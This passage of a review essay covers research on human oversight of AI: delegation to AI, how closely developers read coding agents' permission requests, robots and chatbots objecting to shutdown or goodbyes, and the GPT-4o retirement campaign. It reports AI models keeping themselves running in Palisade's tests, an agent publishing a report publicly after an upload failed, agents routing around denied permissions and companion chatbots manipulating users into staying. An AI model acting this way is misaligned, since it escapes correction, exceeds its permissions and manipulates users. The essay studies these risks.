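Delegators reported less responsibility than people who kept the decision, and this gap was 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. Hüholt takes this as a sign that an AI makes it easier to shed responsibility. But the two groups of delegators reported almost the same level of responsibility. About two-thirds of the extra gap arose because people who kept the decision reported more responsibility when the alternative was an AI. Hüholt also acknowledges that people chose whether to delegate, so those who already wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to do so.

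The second experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to a hypothetical donation. Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a human from 20.7% to 15.9%. This fits the idea that people look for relief when a decision matters and find using an AI easier to justify, but it does not show that they see the AI as an agent that can take over their responsibility.

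The link with perceived agency is weaker. People who delegated to the AI tended to credit AI with more agency than those who didn't, and this difference was 0.29 points larger than when the delegate was a human. However, participants gave these ratings after deciding whether to delegate, so the decision may have influenced the ratings rather than the other way around.

Hüholt found some evidence that wanting to delegate can change people's opinions of AI. When people could delegate to an AI, making the donation real raised their ratings of AI's ability to make such decisions from 2.63 to 2.81 out of 5. When the delegate was a human, the same change had no effect on ratings of AI. People may have rated AI more highly to justify using it. Ratings of AI's capacity for feelings also rose slightly, but ratings of its agency did not, so people seem to justify delegating by seeing the AI as a good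 judge rather than as having goals of its own.

The reasons people gave can support either view. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a human. Those who chose the AI were less likely to say they wanted to hand over responsibility (19%, against 44%), although only 27 people delegated to a human. Hüholt suspects that "a better decision" was partly a respectable excuse, but some people may simply have thought a computer would be good at comparing charities.

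### Agents that shop and send email

None of these experiments varied how agent-like a system seemed while keeping everything else the same. Deng, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Delegation of Purchasing Tasks*, registered a plan for an experiment that would partly do this. They planned to assign about 1,200 people to one of four AI shopping agents: a plain one, one with explanations, a human-like one, or one with both features. Participants would then play a trust game with the agent and rate its ability and how human it seems.

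This design can separate the effect of an explanation from that of a humanlike manner, and show whether the two reinforce each other. But a humanlike manner is a poor proxy for agency, as the chatbot experiments across countries showed. And the trust game measures how much money people will risk on the agent, which may not predict well whether they would let it buy a plane ticket unsupervised.

For *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can edit files and send messages. They gave it five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

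Trust averaged 3.10 for the email and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the other tasks. The wish to approve the agent's actions first was 4.65 for the email and no higher than 2.85 for the other tasks. High stakes alone do not explain the difference, because the assignment check had higher stakes but scored much like the routine tasks. In that task, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, whereas the email went out in the student's name and nobody could take it back.

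All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was sending the message without confirmation. The paper calls their reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work well enough but regrets that it acted without asking. One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have stopped for a review. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file on the computer.

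The evidence that students felt regret without any complaint about quality is less clear. They rated the email 3.70 for success, compared with 4.30 or more for every other task, so a poorer result may explain some of the lower trust. The researchers inferred regret from written comments and did not ask students to rate it. All the students also did the tasks in the same order, and the agent sent messages without showing them to the students first. The study is good evidence that these students wanted a say before an email went out, but it cannot establish which feature of the task mattered most.

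The researchers also did not ask whether the students saw OpenClaw as having goals or making choices, and the students' comments are ambiguous. One student wrote that "there should exist a guardrail", which is a complaint about a product's design. Another objected that the agent had made changes "without my permission", which sounds more like a complaint about an assistant who had overstepped, though someone who saw OpenClaw purely as software could have written either comment.

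Of the 20 students, 14 thought OpenClaw was more capable than ordinary chatbots and 18 thought it was riskier. Seeing it as more capable did not make them willing to leave everything to it, and 15 wanted better previews of its actions. The students had to use OpenClaw for every task, so the study shows where they wanted control, but not what they would have chosen to delegate or whether they would have read the previews carefully.

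The students wanted to see exactly what the agent would do, whereas many people in the die-roll study were content to set a dial and leave the details to a program, possibly because the students would have to answer for the result. A vague instruction can make a dishonest gain easier to accept, but it does little to protect a student whose professor receives a badly worded email signed with her name.

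## Approving a coding agent's actions

The students who tried OpenClaw wanted it to ask before it sent an email. Many coding agents already pause partway through a task to request permission to run a command or change a file, and the developer approves or refuses. On a busy project this can happen hundreds of times a day, and it only works as a safeguard if the developer reads the requests.

Studies of coding agents' approval requests observe oversight directly, which is the last step in a process that starts with seeing a system as an agent. None of them measured whether the developers thought the program had goals, so we can only infer what part that belief played.

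### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how closely people read permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of a routine request. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

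Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Tiredness could explain that fall, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Some probably had a habit of clicking "approve" from their own work. Others may have reasonably judged that a command could do little harm in a test environment that held none of their own code. Developers might be more careful with their own files at stake, or less careful because nobody would be evaluating them.

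The fall within sessions is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been both more likely to reach 50 requests and less likely to notice a dangerous command at any point.

Anthropic published the result while announcing that Claude Code would, by default, stop asking many users to approve each action. The company therefore had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. Even so, a miss rate this high is strong evidence that a person's approval does not mean they have read the request.

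### Single steps and whole plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how careful they are, because most requests are harmless and a developer who read every word might approve just as many. The comparison with plans is more informative, as users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work.

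One reason for the difference is that users see planning as their own job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A language model sorted the decisions, so the percentages are approximate. Someone who rejects a plan may want a different product, so the 39% is a poor measure of how alert users are to danger.

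Many users have also reduced the number of approval requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom but also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes,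 asks a question or the user interrupts it, so one session can contain several turns.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop supervising. But part of the rise in interruptions would occur even if nobody became more watchful, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who quit after ten.

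Users mostly interrupt Claude to get the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and the second was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have prevented damage.

Developers gave similar reasons in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 51% when it changed more than they had asked, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These developers seem to watch mainly for whether the agent is pursuing the right outcome, and less for what it might break, though risky commands may just be less common than misunderstandings.

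### Habit, fatigue and unreadable requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. Frequent approval therefore doesn't necessarily show that practitioners trust the agent.

The requests can also be hard to judge because they usually show a command but not its effects, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Weaknesses in user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports that the paper analyses. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative requests in 31. A developer who approves an uninformative request may have no view about what the agent wants, because she cannot tell what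 it will do.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even reading the finished code line by line may not reveal that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password.

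Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more requests. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and people who know more about the risks may be more likely to recognise their own lapses.

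How much freedom developers gave their agents depended much more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for 2.1%. Some of the variation between developers could come from their beliefs about what an agent is trying to do, which the survey did not ask about. It could also come from their experience, workload or willingness to take risks.

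### A plan as a "faithful proxy"

The nearest evidence on attribution comes from interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers set limits for their agents beforehand, drafted plans with them and reviewed the results, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. When reviewing, many treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. One said he looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between.

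The interviews show that developers rely on agents' plans, but not whether they do so because they see a plan as a statement of intent. People normally rely in this way on a colleague who has told them what she intends to do, but they also expect a washing machine to follow its programme without crediting it with intentions. Some of the developers did talk to their agents like colleagues, and one described asking an agent, "why do you think we need two classes?" Another wanted a list of tasks that a model could "blindly follow", which sounds much more like how people treat a machine.

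Relying on plans is efficient when the agent follows them, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that left little room for surprises. A plan is less useful when something unexpected goes wrong. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and published it on a public code-sharing site instead, which would also have fit a plan to "share the report."

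A supervisor would predict this better by assuming that the agent is trying to get the report shared and will look for another way when one is blocked. Two other beliefs could leave her unprepared. If she thinks the agent shares her aims, she will expect it to care about confidentiality as she does. If she thinks it only carries out a list of steps, she will expect it to stop with an error message.

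The same assumption matters when a developer refuses a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies permission. Practitioners in that study also found that agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. After refusing one command, the developer should therefore pay attention to the next one, which may have the same effect.

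### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can examine every action closely, and it would be wasteful to try. A simple rule is to check an action when

**chance of harm × loss that checking would avert > cost of checking**

The loss that checking would avert is smaller than the whole loss, because people don't notice every problem they look for.

As a made-up example, suppose a developer's time is worth $60 an hour and she needs half a minute to read a command properly, so each check costs $0.50. If a harmful command would cause $2,000 of damage and she would notice it half the time, checking a harmful command prevents $1,000 of damage on average.

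Of every 10,000 commands, 20 are harmful. Two of these are slips, such as a mistyped folder name. The other 18 are shortcuts that help the agent finish its task but that she would never have accepted, such as deleting data that keeps causing an error. The chance of harm is therefore 0.2%, so a check is worth 0.002 × $1,000 = $2.00, and she should read the command.

Now suppose she believes the agent "wants what I want". She still expects slips but no longer expects unacceptable shortcuts, so her estimate of the chance of harm falls to 2 in 10,000. She now values a check at only $0.20, so she stops checking. Because the agent's behaviour has not changed, over 10,000 commands she saves $5,000 of time but suffers, on average, $20,000 of damage that checking would have prevented.

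| The developer's situation | Chance of harm, as she sees it | Average loss averted by checking a harmful command | Value of a check | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, and expects shortcuts | 0.2% | $1,000 | $2.00 | Yes |
| Alert, and believes "it wants what I want" | 0.02% | $1,000 | $0.20 | No |
| Tired, and expects shortcuts | 0.2% | $200 | $0.40 | No |

The belief is a mistake only because this imaginary agent takes some shortcuts she would object to. If it avoided them all, the lower estimate would be correct and she would be right to save her time.

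Someone who sees the agent as a text predictor with no goals could make the same error. They too would expect slips and overlook shortcuts, since people expect shortcuts from a system that is pursuing a goal. Trusting the agent's intentions too much and failing to recognize its goals can therefore both lead a person to approve a command without reading it. A person who suspects the agent of plotting against them would instead overestimate the danger and waste time on harmless requests.

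Approval rates reveal little about attribution, as the last row of the table shows. The developer in that row estimates the danger correctly, but she is so tired that she would notice only one harmful command in ten. Reading the command is no longer worth her time, so she approves it just as the trusting developer does. Anthropic's experiment could not have distinguished these two developers. Researchers would have to ask testers what they expected the agent to do, or describe the same agent differently to different testers and compare how many refused the command.

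The rule also helps explain why people check plans more closely than single commands. One plan governs many actions, so reviewing it for a few minutes can prevent a much larger loss than reviewing one command for the same time.

### Checking without finding anything

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that people often do not know how good their checks are, although the rule assumes that they do. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. The interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and when the system had done well before. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one of them said. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only when something went wrong. One said that an article invented by an AI had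 "snapped me out of it".

This partly follows the checking rule, since a record of success is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the chance of harm. But the record covers only the tasks the system has already done, and only the errors somebody noticed.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. One of these tasks was to add up a member's charges, and the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

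Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one, but the checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases. Many people just reran an example or asked the agent to review its own code. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

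The experiment tested how people review code, not how they answer permission requests, and the researchers planted the defects. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. But the confidence ratings point to a problem that better attributions would not solve. A developer may know that her agent takes shortcuts and still be reassured by a check that could not detect them.

### Automation bias and the tired supervisor

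Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, can affect people who approve an agent's actions as well as people who follow a chatbot's advice. It can occur even when people do not believe the machine has a mind. For example, a driver can follow a navigation system into a dead end without thinking it wants anything.

Developers working outside their expertise may rely on a coding agent because they have no practical way to check it, whatever they think of its aims. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of this. One developer said that when the agent used a library he did not know, he usually had to trust the model. Another had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

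*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" over time. The argument builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator has to step in only when something unusual happens, which is when practice and knowledge matter most.

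Mitchell and colleagues argue that a stream of approval requests from AI agents tires people until they stop reading them. If a company then trains its agent on users' approvals, careless approvals will count as successes. The agent could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not shown that it happens.

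The evidence is stronger for short-term fatigue than for a lasting loss of ability. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the argument, with the reservations already given. But more experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects, though programming skill did help. Neither study followed the same people for years, so a slow decline could still occur.

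One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must approve while keeping track of a long series of steps. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change. Their reply shows that the task is harder, but people might still learn to do it, perhaps by reviewing plans and consequential actions instead of every request.

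Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies such as taking regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, grouping related actions for supervisors to review together, and having supervisors write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse.

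Planted errors might also keep people alert, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference is only suggestive. If it holds up, an occasional planted error would do little to keep a developer alert through a hundred requests a day.

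### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law recognises automation bias by name. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out in full, deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, and ordinary coding work would not usually qualify. The duty falls first on the company that provides the system. It must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

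- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

None of the items in the list depends on whether overseers see the system as an agent. However, understanding what the system can do should include knowing whether it will try to get around a refusal.

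Judging by the studies of coding agents, the article's weakness is that people can have all these abilities and not use them. All of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command. The developers who knew of incidents involving agents were no more careful than the others, though a person can know about incidents without being aware of their own automation bias. A stop button helps only if the person in charge is willing to press it, and people can be reluctant to stop a system.

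For some systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border control and asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A second person helps most if the two work separately, since two approvals may be worth little more than one if each person assumes that the other has looked carefully.

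## Switching off a robot that objects, and retiring GPT-4o

When a developer refuses one command, the agent can try another, but switching it off ends everything it is doing. People may find it harder to switch a system off when it asks them not to. The main experiments on this used small robots and predate today's language models.

### Robots that begged to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had each participant spend eight minutes playing a code-breaking game with iCat, a talking robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable or pushy. Participants knew from the start that they would have to switch it off, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When they were told to do so, an experimenter in another room made the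 robot beg to stay on. Its speech slowed down as the participant turned the dial towards "off".

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took 34.5 seconds on average when the robot had been clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. Each version had only 8 or 11 participants, so these averages are rough. The robot begged in every version, so the experiment could not show whether begging made a difference.

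In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants…*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this directly. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering simple questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. For some, Nao followed a social script with jokes, personal stories and a remark that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For the others, the script was polite but machine-like, and Nao just confirmed each answer and moved on.

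The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. To 43 of them, Nao said "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of staying in the dark. Of these 43, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. The style of the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their decision.

This is good causal evidence that an objection can stop people from switching a machine off, at least when, as here, they have no reason to think it is doing harm. Participants could also choose whether to switch Nao off, whereas Bartneck and colleagues had told theirs to switch the iCat off, which may be why every iCat ended up off. Even with a free choice, 30 of the 43 people who heard Nao object switched it off.

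### The longest hesitation

Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited before they first tried to switch Nao off. They measured from the end of the objection and excluded everyone who never tried.

| Earlier conversation | Nao did not object | Nao objected |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Machine-like | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The researchers had expected people to wait longest when a sociable robot objected, but they waited longer when a machine-like one did. The researchers suggest that the sociable robot's jokes and stories had prepared people for an emotional outburst, while the machine-like robot's plea contradicted what participants had seen of it, so they needed time to make sense of it. Affection does not seem to explain the delay, because people liked the machine-like robot less, and how much they liked a robot did not predict how long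 they waited.

This explanation came after the results, and curiosity might also explain them. People who were enthusiastic about technology waited longer when the robot objected, perhaps to see what it would do next, while people with very negative attitudes to robots waited about as long whether or not it objected. Individual times also varied widely around the average of 14.4 seconds, so a few very slow participants may account for much of that average. A long pause is therefore weaker evidence of reluctance than a decision to leave the robot on.

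### Its will or its fear

Fourteen people left the robot on, including one who had not heard it object. Some gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

The two most common reasons correspond to the two dimensions of mind perception. People who pitied the frightened robot credited it with experience, the capacity to feel, while those who respected its will credited it with agency. Nao's plea expressed both a wish and a fear, so the experiment cannot show which one persuaded people, and the counts for the two reasons, eight and six, are too close to settle the question.

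Other evidence suggests that apparent feelings matter more. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, reluctance to harm a character correlated mainly with its perceived capacity to feel, and players in Oudah and colleagues' money games gave more to robots described as able to feel pain. People who believe a system has goals could even be quicker to switch it off if they think those goals conflict with their own.

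Pauketat and colleagues found that people who read that an AI has feelings also tend to see it as more autonomous, so the two beliefs are hard to separate in practice. In a better test, one robot would object that its schedule is unfinished and another that it is afraid, and participants would have a good reason to switch both off. Researchers should also ask participants what they think the robot wants. Horstmann and colleagues inferred from people's behaviour that the objection made Nao seem autonomous, but they did not report testing this.

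Nao had no wish to stay on, whatever participants believed. The researchers had written its lines, and an experimenter chose when to play them. In Palisade's tests, by contrast, some language models acted to keep themselves running without pleading with anyone. A supervisor who judged by pleas alone would worry about Nao rather than those models.

### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

A language model could argue for its survival much more persuasively than Nao's script did, but there seems to be no published experiment on whether people hesitate to delete a model that objects. The closest evidence is on companion chatbots that object when a user says goodbye.

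In a May 2025 experiment reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent it a farewell message. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) describes six manipulative tactics covered by the research, such as pleading, ignoring the farewell, and implying that the user needed the chatbot's consent to leave. All six kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary reply did, though the more aggressive replies made some participants feel angry, guilty or creeped out. Chatbots from five of the six companies studied used such tactics.

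These results show that a chatbot's objection can delay the end of a conversation, but a user who stays to argue has not necessarily taken its distress seriously. Saying goodbye also does the chatbot no lasting harm, even in the user's imagination, because it will still be there the next day. In 2025, people who expected to lose a chatbot permanently reacted very differently, although the chatbot had no part in the decision to retire it.

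### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT since May 2024. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours and let paying customers use GPT-4o again.

OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. The share must have been higher among the paying users who had the option. Developers could still use versions of GPT-4o in their own products.

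*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. They came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained, if any. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% expressed what Lai calls "instrumental dependency", and 6% expressed both. Another theme, treating the model as more than a tool, appeared in 33%. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten themes.

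In the published counts, only 55 posts, or 3.7%, mentioned productivity or automation. Most of the other posts in the "instrumental dependency" group were about feeling respected, remembered or understood, although the label suggests a need for a work tool.

Lai's themes also do not separate grief over one's own loss from concern for the model. The posts contain at least four kinds of objection:

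| Objection | Example from the posts | Share of Lai's posts |
|---|---|---|
| The model would be harmed | "We all want to live." | Not counted |
| The user loses a relationship | "I lost my digital friend" | About 27% |
| The user loses a useful tool | "a huge blow to business" | About 4% |
| The user loses a choice | "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel." | About 23% |

The last figure is an estimate. Lai used lists of phrases to detect complaints about lost choice, but checks against human readers showed that the lists missed most of these complaints. Those checks imply that readers found an explicit complaint about lost choice in about 23% of posts.

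Only the first objection requires a belief that GPT-4o could be harmed. A person can grieve for a lost companion without thinking that it suffers, just as they can grieve for a house or a fictional character. The categories also overlap. The user who wrote "I want to be able to pick who I talk to" was demanding a choice, but also called the model "who".

Posts that explicitly complained about losing choice were about twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (31% against 15%), but hardly more likely to use that of grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about rights. Part of the link may come from overlap between the phrase lists, since "removed without consent" counted as a complaint about choice and "consent" counted as language about rights.

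### What the campaigners demanded

In a larger study of the whole campaign, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Yiwen Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count towards two reasons.

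The demands were less personal. In 46% of the posts that demanded something, people wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to the model. About 12% fell under "Rights and Welfare", a category that covers both the moral status of AI and the rights of its users. Even if all of these were about the model's own welfare, they would be only about 6% of the posts clear enough to classify.

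Most of the campaign's public demands therefore did not depend on GPT-4o being able to suffer. Some people may have believed it could and still asked for accountability, which is easier to defend in public. The percentages are provisional, because a language model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet checked its sorting of the demands against human judgement.

### Whether the empathy had gone

Many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (March 2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They sent three OpenAI models the same scripted messages in 14 emotional conversations, such as one with a lonely retiree and one with a teenager who self-harms. They ran each conversation five times per model and used an automated system to score all 2,100 replies.

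| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that was scored as risky. In the conversation with the teenager, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

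Keeman and Keeman think users remembered GPT-4o's best moments because the quality of its replies varied more than that of GPT-5-mini's. Their data only partly fit this explanation, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more but users mounted no comparable campaign for it. They answer that o4-mini was mainly a model for developers, but OpenAI also offered it in ChatGPT.

The study is modest evidence that users were wrong about empathy. The scoring system is a product of the first author's company, and nobody compared its scores with human ratings. The researchers did not test the full GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o for most users. Wu points out that OpenAI never gave developers a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, so the researchers may not have tested the version users knew either. The scripted conversations also lacked the months of shared history that many users missed.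 Two models can also score equally well on empathy and still differ noticeably in manner.

### Attachment and oversight

Naito (2025) argues in *The GPT-4o Shock* that people's attachment to a model makes it harder to correct after release. Once people regard a model as a companion, they experience its removal or a safety change as the loss of someone close. Their protests make the change harder for the company to carry out, so it may keep an outdated or unsafe model running. On this view, companies and regulators have limited time to act before attachment becomes widespread.

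Naito's data support only the first step. Among 150 posts from the first two days of the protest, 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts expressed attachment. The posters had chosen to comment on the change, and the study did not measure how their posts affected OpenAI's decisions.

Events give the argument some support. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day or so and kept it for another six months. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also move sensitive or emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had chosen. In Wu's study, 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed this or other interventions in the model's behaviour. If GPT-4o was worse at noticing a crisis, some users were defending a weakness they had little chance of seeing.

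But OpenAI did eventually retire the model, and it gave commercial reasons. One of its employees had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that it did not behave as its developers should want, and hoped it would die soon, but the official announcement did not mention any such concern. The episode therefore shows that customers can delay a product decision, but not that they could stop a company from withdrawing a model it considered dangerous.

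People can also reasonably object to a model's retirement whatever they believe about its mind. A writer who has spent a year learning to work with GPT-4o loses a useful tool when it disappears overnight, just as she would if a company withdrew her editing software. OpenAI accepted this when it said some users had needed more time. Users may also notice faults in the replacement that the company's tests missed, and the company would not learn about them if it dismissed every complaint as misplaced affection.

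Objections threaten oversight more when no explanation or substitute could resolve them. A user who wants a particular style might accept a newer model that reproduces it, and one who wants more notice might be satisfied with a few months. But the user who wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", would probably not be satisfied by a similar model or more notice.

Naito recommends gradual changes and short periods when both the old and new models are available. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026, after six months in which subscribers could use both, yet #keep4o posts peaked around the final retirement. Two weeks may have been too short, or the remaining users may have been the most attached, in which case more notice might only have prolonged their campaign.

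## Who is blamed when an AI system does harm

When an AI system does harm, people who see it as an agent can also blame the system itself. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center allocated early COVID-19 vaccine doses to some administrators and remote workers but to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians, who were working on the front line. The centre's leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", while some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

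In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) starts from this case and asks whether people blame the people behind an AI system less when they see a mind in it. The three studies used short stories about harm that had already happened to somebody else. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### A vaccine program called Tay

In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's ability to plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government.

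People assigned the AI 7.8% of the responsibility on average, much less than they assigned any other party. People who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of perceived mind assigned it about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 points less. Perceived experience predicted blame of the AI better than perceived agency did.

These are only correlations, so Joo ran two experiments that varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. In one, some of the 163 participants read about a vaccine program called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. Others read about an unnamed program that did the same thing. The other experiment gave 101 participants a scenario in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For half of them, the AI was called Tony and described as "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and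 could make intentional decisions.

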